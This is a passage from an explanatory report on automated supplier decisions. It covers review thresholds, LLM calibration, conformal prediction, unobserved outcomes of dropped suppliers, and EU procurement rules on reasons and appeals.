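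In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ones that only explained the advice, though they liked them less. A purchasing system could show the reviewer the delivery records and ask for a decision before revealing the agent's recommendation.

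The buyer should also test its reviewers. It can occasionally insert a recommendation it knows to be wrong, such as dropping a punctual supplier because of delays at the buyer's own dock, and count how many reviewers reject it. Staff should know that these tests happen, and the software must not carry out a test recommendation even if someone approves it.

### Is review worth the delay and the cost?

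The main objection to human review is that it removes much of the benefit of automation. In some of Walmart's online auctions, up to 150 suppliers bid over several rounds in about two hours. A Walmart executive told MIT Sloan Management Review that a buyer would need months to do the same in person. Walmart would lose much of that speed if every result had to wait for approval. Reviewers with too many cases would also rush, as they did in the 11-hour review at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

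The cost is a good reason to review few decisions, but a poor reason to review none. A review pays for itself if

p × q × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss from the error and *c* is the cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs $500 in staff time and catches only one error in five. For the $0.50 part, even if just one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a review saves an average of 0.001 × 0.2 × $300 million = $60,000, so even poor reviewers are worth having for critical suppliers. For the cleaning cloths, if one recommendation in ten is wrong and each mistake costs $1,000, a review saves an average of $20. Even a reviewer who caught every error would save an average of only $100, less than the review costs, so the software should act alone.

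Ford's figures suggest the number of reviews can stay manageable. Only 9% of the sites in its analysis had a very high impact, and most had none. The company first has to collect stock levels and replacement times, which takes work, but it can start with the parts that would run out soonest.

Delay also does little harm if the buyer keeps ordering in the meantime. The car manufacturer spends $1,000 a day on the $0.50 part, which it needs anyway. If the agent flags a possible defect, staff can set the batch aside while they investigate. They can also start testing a second supplier at once, which helps if the defect is real.

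## Confidence thresholds for dropping a supplier

To decide who should review a proposal to drop a supplier, a buyer needs to know how likely the proposal is to be wrong, as well as how large the loss from a mistake would be. Many systems give each judgement a confidence score, which is the estimated probability that the judgement is right. A buyer could let software drop a supplier automatically when the score for a prediction that the supplier will fail is, say, 90% or higher, and refer less certain cases to a person.

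Whether a confidence threshold works depends on where the buyer sets it and how accurate the confidence scores are. The evidence comes from worked examples with invented figures, experiments on LLMs, one simulated purchasing task, and research in fields such as credit and medicine. None of it concerns real decisions to drop suppliers.

### A threshold based on costs

Let *p* be the probability that a supplier fails, *F* the loss if the buyer keeps it and it fails, and *D* the loss if the buyer drops it although it would have performed. Keeping the supplier costs *p* × *F* on average, and dropping it costs (1 − *p*) × *D*. Dropping is therefore cheaper if

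p × F > (1 − p) × D, or p > D ÷ (D + F).

Suppose a pump maker buys labels from a printer and pump housings from a foundry. The pump maker can replace the printer within days, so dropping it by mistake costs $20,000, while keeping it until it fails costs $80,000 in rush orders and late shipments. The confidence cut-off for dropping the printer is therefore 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 80,000) = 0.2. The foundry is a critical supplier, and dropping it by mistake costs $4 million in lost production. Keeping it until it fails costs $1 million, so its cut-off is 0.8.

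*F* is smaller than *D*, the loss from a mistaken drop, because both count only the extra loss compared with the right decision. If the foundry is going to fail, production will suffer whatever the buyer does, so *F* is only the value of the head start that an early drop would give the buyer in finding a replacement.

A single threshold of 90% for all suppliers would be far too high for the printer. At a 50% risk of failure, the software would keep the printer at an average cost of $40,000, even though dropping it would cost $10,000. The cut-off also depends heavily on the estimate of *D*. If a mistaken drop of the foundry actually cost $400,000, its cut-off would fall from 0.8 to 0.29.

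### When to refer a case

Suppose the software can refer a case to a reviewer for $2,000, and the reviewer is always right. Referral is cheaper than keeping the supplier if *p* × *F* is more than $2,000, and cheaper than dropping it if (1 − *p*) × *D* is more than $2,000. For the printer, referral is the cheapest option when *p* is between 2,000 ÷ 80,000 = 0.025 and 1 − 2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.9. For the foundry, the range is 0.002 to 0.9995, so the reviewer would decide almost every case.

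Referring uncertain cases to a person is a version of the reject option that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the simplest form, in which both kinds of error cost the same. If a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, the software decides alone only when *p*, the estimated probability that the supplier should be dropped, is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

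*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. This matters less for the printer than for the foundry. The software only has to put the probability on the right side of a cut-off, so it makes no difference whether the printer's risk is 0.93 or 0.97. For the foundry, the software would have to distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999, and hardly any buyer has records of enough failed suppliers to do that.

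No reviewer is always right, either. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the reviewer's errors to the cost of a referral. If the reviewer is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a referral costs

$2,000 + e × (p × F + (1 − p) × D).

The table shows the effect of an error rate of 10%.

| | Label printer | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
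| Cut-off for dropping without review | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Refer if the reviewer is always right | 0.025 to 0.9 | 0.002 to 0.9995 |
| Refer if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time | 0.054 to 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.97 |

The foundry's lower limit rises because a reviewer who is wrong in one case out of ten would sometimes drop a good foundry, and these mistakes cost an average of $400,000 per review. When the confidence score is below 0.31, it is cheaper for the software to keep buying without asking anyone. Above 0.97, the formula allows the software to drop the foundry without human review, which is sensible only if a score of 0.97 is accurate.

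The formula also assumes that reviewers' errors don't depend on the software's score. In practice, people often follow the software's advice, and a reviewer who always follows it adds $2,000 to the cost without preventing any mistakes.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a buyer has 10,000 suppliers, of which 100 will fail within a year. A model catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 suppliers. It flags 585 suppliers in total, and only 90 of them (15%) will fail.

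If all the suppliers are like the label printer, the buyer's choices cost the following:

| What the buyer does | Mistaken drops | Missed failures | Total cost, including reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every supplier | 0 | 100 | $8.0 million |
| Drops every flagged supplier | 495 | 10 | $10.7 million |
| Refers flagged suppliers to a reviewer who is always right | 0 | 10 | $2.0 million |
| Refers them to a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time | about 50 | 19 | $3.7 million |

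Dropping every flagged supplier costs the printer more than having no model, because a flagged supplier has a 15% risk of failure and the printer's cut-off for dropping one is 20%. The flags are still very useful for deciding which suppliers a person should review.

Data from real companies show a similar pattern. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues, 2025) used about a million yearly records of firms in Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, of which about 0.3% preceded financial distress a year later. XGBoost, a widely used prediction method, caught 30% of these cases, and 15% of its alarms were correct. Yet given one firm heading for distress and one healthy firm, it would rate the first as riskier about 97% of the time. Both results are possible because healthy firms far outnumber distressed ones.

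Kostrzewa and colleagues defined distress by three financial ratios rather than by insolvency, so a firm they classed as distressed might still deliver on time. They chose the alarm threshold to balance false alarms against missed cases, without considering what each kind of error would cost a buyer.

### Why a high score can be wrong

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that 80% of the suppliers it rates at 80% risk fail. The cost rule requires good calibration, but calibration isn't enough. In the example above, a model that gave every supplier a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A good model must also give higher risk scores to the suppliers that fail than to the rest.

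Buyers may find calibration hard to check because few suppliers get high risk scores. If ten suppliers each have a stated 80% risk of failing and six fail, the scores may look too high, but even with perfect calibration, six or fewer would fail about one time in eight.

A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when conditions change. If a recession raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the same model flags 925 suppliers, of which 450 (49%) will fail. A score based on the earlier years would still put their risk at 15%.

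Wrong data are harder to deal with. A model that reads a liquidation notice should put the risk of failure near 100%, but in the case of Taylor & Sons the notice belonged to another company. Given that record, a model would reasonably have been confident enough for the case not to be referred. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an LLM agent cannot detect uncertainty that comes from its tools and surroundings by examining itself.

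A buyer can allow for this by estimating how often its records are wrong. If one liquidation notice in 500 is on the wrong company's record, a notice alone can't justify more than about 99.8% confidence. That is below the foundry's upper limit of 99.95%, so a person should still check the case.

An agent's confidence in a whole task can also be wrong even when its confidence in each step is accurate. Suppose an assessment takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60% if errors are independent, but 95% if they always occur together. In tests with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related, and that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple estimate based on the step number.

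### How well LLMs judge their own accuracy

LLMs are usually overconfident, especially on hard tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. On easy questions they were often underconfident. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34% when the true probability was below 10%. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on this task.

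Agents that carry out longer tasks can be less well calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Calibration was best when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs in the work. A purchasing agent might be better calibrated if it had to look for evidence against dropping the supplier, though nobody appears to have tested this.

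A stronger model can still be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine (10%). The model had chosen the problems itself, keeping those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems whose chances it overestimated. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. It resolved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

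*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, Lightning Rod Labs, 2026) reports the test closest to purchasing. Models read recent news and estimated the chance that an index of supply disruption for a country or product would rise sharply the next month. The index rose sharply in 10.4% of the 452 cases. GPT-5's forecasts were worse than giving the historical average every time. Of the tenth of cases it rated riskiest, only 8.7% had a sharp rise.

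Turtel and colleagues also trained an open model on earlier cases, rewarding it for giving high probabilities to what then happened. Its average calibration error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 13 for GPT-5, and 35% of the tenth of cases it rated riskiest had a disruption. Training on outcomes helped, but about two-thirds of the strongest warnings were still false. The study left out data from before 2022 to avoid the pandemic, so it is unclear how well the model would do in a similar crisis.

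Calibration also varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four answers with 25% confidence gives 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A buyer that switches to a smaller model of the same family may therefore need a new threshold.

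Sometimes confidence scores contain no useful information. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to identify a teenager's answer. For five of them, higher confidence did not mean a better chance of being right. The scores mostly reflected which model gave them, since some models are always more confident than others. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that LLMs' risk scores, though also poorly calibrated, often helped to decide which cases a model should leave alone, especially on tasks that the model did well.

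Real data show whether a firm defaulted, but never its true risk of defaulting. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented companies whose default risk can be calculated exactly. One short memo describes a healthcare business in a recession with strong cash flow and few chances to refinance its debt, and the business's true risk is 12.3%. Of 16 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true risks in these credit cases. Seeing more past cases with their outcomes improved the credit estimates of both models tested for this, but made one of them worse at predicting whether journals would accept papers.

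The safest use of an LLM's score is to rank suppliers for review. Before using it as a probability, the buyer should replace it with the share of similar past cases that turned out as predicted. In the study of conjectures, the model resolved three (38%) of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%. If a purchasing agent were equally overconfident, a stated risk of 82% would exceed the foundry's 80% cut-off, but the corrected risk would be far below it.

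Many LLMs also give the same few round numbers as probability estimates. In Kostrzewa and colleagues' study, Llama-3.3's bankruptcy estimates clustered around 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. With such scores, raising the threshold from 0.69 to 0.71 could change the decision on many suppliers at once, even though raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 would change almost nothing.

### What conformal methods guarantee

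Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a list of possible outcomes. It guarantees how often the list will include the right one, even if the model is poorly calibrated. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which would work like this for suppliers:

1. The buyer sets aside, say, 99 past suppliers whose outcomes it knows and whose data did not go into training the model.
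2. For each one, it subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A large result means the model was badly wrong.
3. It sorts the results. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new supplier, it makes the same calculation for "performs" and "fails" and lists each outcome whose result is within the limit.

Suppose the software lists each outcome whose score is within a limit of 0.6. A supplier with a 10% risk of failure scores 0.1 for "performs" and 0.9 for "fails", so the list contains only "performs" and the software keeps the supplier. At a 90% risk, the list contains only "fails" and the software drops the supplier. At 50%, the list contains both outcomes and the software refers the case to a person. Singh and colleagues use this rule and also refer a case when the list is empty.

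The guarantee holds only if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A recession or a new type of supplier can break this assumption. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), which tested the method on molecules, stresses that the guarantee depends on the past cases and not on the model. Even when the past cases were suitable, the method's selections were no more accurate than those of a simple ranking that picked the same number of molecules.

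The guarantee also holds only on average across all suppliers. If 1% of suppliers fail, a method that lists "performs" as the only possible outcome for every supplier is right 99% of the time but misses every failure. Singh and colleagues found this problem in tests on 15 datasets, including credit defaults and truck breakdowns. With a 90% target, the usual method can include the right outcome for fewer than 1% of rare cases. Setting a separate limit for each outcome raised that share by an average of 62 percentage points.

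Separate limits still don't guarantee that most automatic drops are correct. Suppose the method ensures that no more than 1% of good suppliers get a list containing only "fails". With 9,900 good suppliers, that allows 99 mistaken drops. If 90 failing suppliers get the same list, the software drops 189 suppliers and is wrong about more than half of them, although the guarantee holds. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) explains that conformal prediction gives no guarantee for lists with only one outcome, the ones that would lead to automatic action.

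*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method that instead controls the error rate among the answers the system does give. This is closer to what a buyer needs, because it could limit the share of automatic decisions that are wrong. To limit wrong drops, the buyer would have to apply the method to drops separately and know how the dropped suppliers would have performed.

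### The outcome nobody sees

Buyers rarely learn how a dropped supplier would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come to court.

In the example with 10,000 suppliers, suppose the buyer drops all 585 that the model flags. It then sees ten failures among the 9,415 suppliers it kept, so the model appears to be 99.9% accurate. The model was actually wrong about 505 suppliers, the ten that failed and 495 that it flagged by mistake, so its accuracy was about 95%. The ten failures are a reason to lower the threshold and drop more suppliers, but the buyer's records don't show the 495 mistaken drops, which are a reason not to.

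Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one type of case and all the accepted cases turn out well. Retraining on those cases alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available. The same could happen to a buyer that kept only suppliers with no late deliveries. Its model would predict with increasing confidence that such suppliers perform, with no data on how the others would have done.

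Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who never had a diagnostic test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites earlier research showing that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort its measured performance.

Statistical corrections rely on strong assumptions. Lenders use the repayment records of accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid, but *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a study that found this works only under narrow conditions. The estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) require that every type of case had some chance of acceptance, and that the recorded facts account for any link between the decision and the outcome. If a buyer drops a supplier after a worrying phone call that nobody recorded, the recorded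 facts probably don't account for that link.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses two other approaches. The first uses differences between decision-makers. If a lenient buyer keeps suppliers that a strict colleague would drop, the company can see how those suppliers perform. The comparison is fair only if both buyers deal with similar suppliers, but companies usually divide suppliers among buyers by type of product. In the second approach, experts estimate how a dropped supplier would have performed, which helps only if they don't make the same mistakes as the software.

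A buyer could also check how a dropped supplier performs for other customers. If the supplier keeps delivering on time, the drop was probably a mistake. If it goes out of business, however, that would not prove the software was right, because losing the buyer's orders may have caused the failure.

### Ways to find mistaken drops

The most direct solution is to keep some of the suppliers that the software would drop. Suppose the buyer randomly selects 60 of the 585 flagged suppliers and keeps ordering from them as before. About nine will fail and 51 will perform. If the software had given them an 80% risk of failure, the buyer would know that the scores were far too high. The buyer could also estimate the share of mistaken drops among all 585 to within about nine percentage points.

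The nine failures would cost $720,000 if the suppliers were like the label printer, but avoiding 51 mistaken drops would save $1.02 million. The trial saves money here because the software's rule is so poor. With a better rule, the buyer would have to spend money on the trial to get the information. Choosing at random also means that the decision to keep a supplier can't depend on anything missing from the buyer's records. But a buyer should not keep a supplier at random if it knows that the supplier's failure could injure someone.

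Trial orders are cheaper. The buyer moves most of its business elsewhere but places a small order with the old supplier every month, and punctual deliveries can restore the supplier's score. If the part needs approval, continued orders may also make it easier for the buyer to return to the supplier. However, a firm that delivers 50 seals on time may not manage 5,000, and it may refuse small orders or treat them as unimportant.

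Reducing a supplier's volume by, say, half gives better evidence because the orders are still substantial, and it limits the loss if the supplier fails. But the cut itself may lead the supplier to give its best production slots to another customer and begin to deliver late, which would seem to confirm the software's prediction. Under the UK grocery code, such a cut could also count as de-listing and require notice.

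Before relying on the model, the buyer can run it without letting it affect decisions. The software scores every supplier, staff decide as usual without seeing the scores, and the buyer later compares the scores with what happened. The buyer learns how suppliers that the software would have dropped perform when staff keep them, but learns nothing about the suppliers that staff drop. The test can also take a long time. If 1% of suppliers fail each year, a buyer with 300 suppliers sees about three failures a year, too few to check a threshold. Such a buyer could test the model on more frequent events, such as late deliveries, although a model that predicts delays well may not predict failures.

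Trial runs and random retention work best together. A trial run, in which the software's decisions aren't carried out, can show whether its confidence scores are reliable. Once the software makes real decisions, the buyer can keep checking the scores by retaining a random sample of the suppliers it would have dropped. Neither method justifies dropping critical suppliers automatically, because a buyer has too few of them to measure a very small error rate.

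### When an agent should ask a person

In the examples so far, a referral costs $2,000, but the true cost rises when a reviewer has many cases waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, from October 2026, studies several AI agents that can all question the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. It can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information.

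Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let *r* be the chance that the records contain the answer and *s* the chance that a search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

r × s × (1 − s)ᵏ ÷ (1 − r + r × (1 − s)ᵏ).

With *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, the values in the purchasing experiment, the first search succeeds 24% of the time and the second only 6%. An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search a limited number of times and then ask the person. The limit depends on how disruptive the interruption is, what resources a search takes and how long the person is likely to take to answer.

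An agent that has other work to do can do better by asking sooner. For example, if it still has to calculate the suppliers' costs, it can ask about the deadline immediately and do the calculation while it waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it. Frequent questions therefore don't necessarily mean that an agent is performing poorly.

The best order for the person to answer questions depends on all the questions waiting. In the study's example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B's answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, it is better to answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because A may then not need an answer from the person.

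The study proposes a rule that calculates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and adds up these delays. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the rule's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking.

The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could meet a hidden delivery deadline. The agents chose correctly all 640 times. They also recognised all 91 sets of documents that contained the deadline and rejected all 276 that contained only misleading material, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. The differences in cost therefore came only from when the agents searched or asked.

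| Person available | Cost of a search | New rule's average cost | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Low | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Always | High | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| A quarter of the time | Low | 31.5 | 42.1 |
| A quarter of the time | High | 40.3 | 46.6 |

The costs are in the study's own units and combine delays, searches and questions. Coordination helped most when the person was rarely available. But the results varied widely, and each row covers only ten sets of four tasks.

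The experiment is a good test of how to share a reviewer's time, but its task was easier than deciding whether to drop a supplier. The agents could identify exactly what information they lacked, never acted on a guess, and always received a correct answer. An agent that reads a false record of late deliveries may not identify any need to ask a question.

A buyer can still apply the main result when reviewers are busy by assigning a higher cost to each referral. If that cost rises from $2,000 to $6,000 and reviewers are always right, the label printer's referral range narrows from 0.025–0.9 to 0.075–0.7. The foundry's range hardly changes, from 0.002–0.9995 to 0.006–0.9985. A busy department would therefore leave more decisions about easily replaced suppliers to the software and still review almost every decision about critical ones.

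## Reasons and appeals in public tenders: the EU and Albania

A private company can usually stop buying from a supplier without giving a reason, unless special rules apply, such as the UK grocery code. A public buyer in the European Union must justify its choice to the firms that lose, and those firms can appeal to a body independent of the buyer. These rules are older than LLMs but apply however the buyer scores bids.

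No court in the EU appears to have ruled on a bid that an AI system scored. Two Italian rulings from 2025, both in one dispute over a cleaning tender for the health service, concern a bidder that used AI. The third-placed firm argued that the winner's bid was unreliable because the winner had used ChatGPT. A court in Lazio accepted that a bid may include such systems, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Public Contracts*. The dispute then went to Italy's Council of State, and Bird & Bird's *AI in tenders* discusses its October 2025 ruling. The evidence on AI scoring therefore comes from legislation, rulings on scoring by people, and statements about Diella, an AI system that Albania made a minister in September 2025.

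### What a losing bidder can demand

Most of the duties come from two directives, which are EU laws that each member state writes into its own legislation. Directive 2014/24/EU covers ordinary public contracts, and the Remedies Directive of 1989, amended in 2007, covers appeals. With some exceptions, they require the following:

- The buyer must publish its award criteria in advance, normally with their weights.
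- It must send losing bidders a summary of its reasons with the award decision. If a bidder asks in writing, the buyer has 15 days to explain why it rejected the bid and what was better about the winner's.
- It must then wait at least ten days before signing the contract, if it sent the decision electronically. This is the standstill period.
- A firm facing exclusion for past misconduct may show that it has put things right, for example by paying compensation and changing its staff or procedures. Lawyers call this self-cleaning. A buyer that finds the measures insufficient must explain why.
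- An independent body must be able to suspend the procedure and set aside an unlawful decision. If a bidder challenges the award, the buyer cannot sign until that body has ruled, at least on whether to suspend the award.

The directives apply only to larger contracts. For central government, the threshold is €140,000 for supplies and most services. Most tail spend, where AI agents are most likely to act alone, therefore falls outside the directives.

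The duties also mainly concern choosing and excluding bidders, not ending a running contract. But if a buyer ends a contract early because of serious failings, other public buyers can exclude the firm from their tenders for up to three years. A supplier that one buyer drops by mistake can therefore lose work with many others.

### Scoring by rules the bidders never saw

In *Dimarso* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a buyer need not publish its scoring method, but should normally set it before opening the bids. The method must not change the published criteria or their weights. If an LLM scores the bids, its instructions are part of that method. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Sahil Lavingia revised his instructions when the program missed contracts he expected it to flag. A public buyer in the EU that did the same after opening the bids would risk an appeal.

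Belgium's Council of State, its highest administrative court, annulled a contract award by the city of Sint-Truiden in 2024 for faults that an LLM could easily repeat. According to TenderWolf's *ICT management Sint-Truiden*, the city used sub-criteria and a ten-point scale that it had neither set nor announced in advance. It also raised the highest-scoring bid to 100% and rescaled the others to match, which distorted the balance between the criteria.

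Rescaling can change the winner. In an invented example, price is worth 40 points and quality 60, and the evaluators give Bid E 6 out of 10 for quality and Bid F 4 out of 10.

| | Bid E | Bid F |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 25 | 40 |
| Quality as marked | 36 | 24 |
| **Total** | **61** | **64** |
| Quality after rescaling | 60 | 40 |
| **Total after rescaling** | **85** | **80** |

F wins on the evaluators' marks, but rescaling widens the quality gap from 12 points to 20, so E wins. An LLM that reads both bids together may do something similar without a formula, by giving the better plan full marks and judging the other against it. Marking each bid separately against a written scale reduces this risk.

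An LLM may also improvise when a tender's rules can't be applied to a bid. Actiris, the Brussels employment service, received a bid of zero euros for its meal vouchers and could not apply its price formula to it. A common formula divides the lowest price by each bidder's price, which for a bid of zero means dividing zero by zero. Actiris gave both bidders the maximum score for price, and the Council of State annulled the award in April 2026, as TenderWolf's *A meal voucher priced at zero* reports. An LLM told to score every bid will probably produce a number in such a case too. Ordinary software would stop with an error, which is safer because a person then has to decide what the published rules allow.

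### Reasons, past faults and review

Bidders have little time to use the reasons they receive. The standstill period may last only ten days, but the buyer has 15 days to answer a request for more detail, so the contract may be signed before the answer arrives. The summary sent with the decision therefore has to give a bidder enough detail to judge whether to appeal, which a bare score such as "Your maintenance plan scored 4 out of 10" does not do.

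In Germany, the Federal Administrative Court upheld a bidder's right under freedom of information law to the full reasoning on its own bids, Pinsent Masons reports. An employment agency had released only the individual scores, citing confidentiality. If an LLM had scored those bids, the agency would have had to work out what the full reasoning was.

Self-cleaning is difficult to assess for any system that relies on past records. Suppose a cleaning firm lost a hospital contract in 2024 because of missed shifts, then replaced its manager and compensated the hospital. The buyer must weigh these measures against the seriousness of the failure. A scorecard has no field for them. An LLM can read the firm's letter about them if instructed to, but it cannot check with the hospital that the money arrived unless someone gives it a way to do so.

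A firm with a false record needs a different remedy. A buyer may exclude a bidder that is being wound up, so the liquidation notice wrongly entered against Taylor & Sons could also have lost it public contracts. The firm had no misconduct to put right, so it needed the buyer to check the company number before acting.

Paris and Esmail (2024), in *Analysing the potential pitfalls of “AI-judication” in Public Procurement*, warn that review may become futile if it relies on the AI used in the original decision. Running the same model again on the same text will tend to repeat its errors, and the review body could mistake a close match between the two results for confirmation.

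MaltaToday's *Court of Appeal orders full re-evaluation of border control procurement* reports that evaluators in a Maltese tender had reviewed a bidder's explanation of its very low price hastily, without proper documentation and under pressure from a senior official. The court ordered a new, independent committee to evaluate all the offers again. For an LLM-scored tender, the equivalent would be reviewers who read the bids before they see the model's scores.

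### What the buyer should record

Under Directive 2014/24/EU, a buyer must keep enough documentation to justify its decisions at every stage, for at least three years after the award. The directive has no special rules for LLMs, but to defend a score before a review body, a buyer would probably need:

- the bid as submitted, and the exact text that reached the model, since Lavingia's program read only the start of each contract
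- the criteria, weights and complete instructions, with proof that they existed before anyone opened the bids
- the model's name, version and settings, because an update can change its choices
- the score on each criterion, the passages it rests on, and the results of any repeat runs, including those the buyer did not use
- the name of the person responsible, what that person saw, and any scores they changed

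The company that runs the model may withdraw it within the three years, so the buyer should not count on being able to run it again. If the model is still available, a review body can repeat the scoring to see how much the scores vary. For example, if F lost by one point and its quality score varies between 3 and 6 over 20 runs, the result depended on chance, whatever reasons the buyer gave.

An explanation written afterwards cannot replace this record, because an LLM's stated reasons may not be what decided the score. Suppose the buyer asks the model why F's maintenance plan scored 4, and it answers that the plan has too little detail on response times. The buyer can test this explanation by telling the model in a fresh session that the plan scored 8 and asking why. If the model justifies the 8 just as convincingly, the buyer cannot learn from its explanations how it scored the bid.

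People also write their reasons after they decide. Courts check whether the stated reasons support the decision under the published criteria, and don't require a record of how the person reached it. An explanation drafted by an LLM might therefore be lawful if the responsible official reads the bid, checks each point and is prepared to defend the explanation. If the official signs without reading the bid, no person has judged it or can answer the review body's questions about it.

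### The reform proposed in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act, a single regulation that would replace three directives from 2014, including the one on ordinary public contracts. The proposal's full title, reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026), lists the laws it would repeal or amend. The list does not include the Remedies Directive, so the standstill period and independent review would apparently remain.

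In *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, Jones Day considers the act unlikely to be adopted before late 2027. The act would apply two years after it enters into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. The current directives will therefore probably govern tenders until at least late 2029.

The proposal would give buyers more reason to use LLMs. Quality would normally have to make up at least 30% of the score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts. A formula can compare prices, but plans for training staff or reducing waste have to be read and judged. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* doesn't mention AI systems that score bids, though it does mention Arachne+, a tool that gives risk scores for fraud and conflicts of interest.

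Automated eligibility checks would matter more to a wrongly excluded firm. Software would look up a bidder in national databases, so the firm would not have to send the same certificates to every buyer, which should help small firms. But a false entry in one database could count against a firm in tenders across the EU, much as the false record of Taylor & Sons' liquidation spread through data feeds. A correction would have to reach every connected system just as quickly as the error.

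In a new procedure for recurring purchases, a buyer with too many interested suppliers could choose at random which ones to invite. A random draw is easy to justify if the buyer records how it was made, because anyone can then repeat it and get the same list.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's proposal would also have abolished self-cleaning for mandatory exclusions, which follow convictions for serious offences such as corruption. Firms excluded on other grounds could still have used it. The draft called for traceable decisions, but the Open Contracting Partnership objects in *A digital backbone for EU’s procurement vision* (2026) that the rules for recording security-related exclusions and the weights of criteria have yet to be written. It wants this information to be public and machine-readable by default. Publishing it would help bidders detect a change in the weights, but not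 a change in an LLM's instructions.

### Why the AI Act and data protection law offer little help

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, including logging and human oversight, on the uses it classes as high-risk. In *Where does the proposed EU AI Act place procurement?*, Sanchez-Graells found nothing on procurement in the originally proposed list of high-risk uses. The nearest entry concerned people's eligibility for public assistance. The list adopted in 2024 also omits supplier selection.

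The list may cover some borderline cases. It includes software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, which a buyer might use to screen a self-employed electrician. It also includes the recruitment of individuals, under a heading that mentions access to self-employment, so it might apply to a public body choosing freelance interpreters. AI that helps judges apply the law is on the list too, so a court could face stricter rules for the software it uses in an appeal than the buyer faced for the software that picked the winner.

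The act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only where a listed system was involved. The Commission can add uses only within the list's existing areas, and supplier selection fits none of them well. In a later post, *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells argues that the emerging rules leave public buyers' own use of digital technology largely unregulated.

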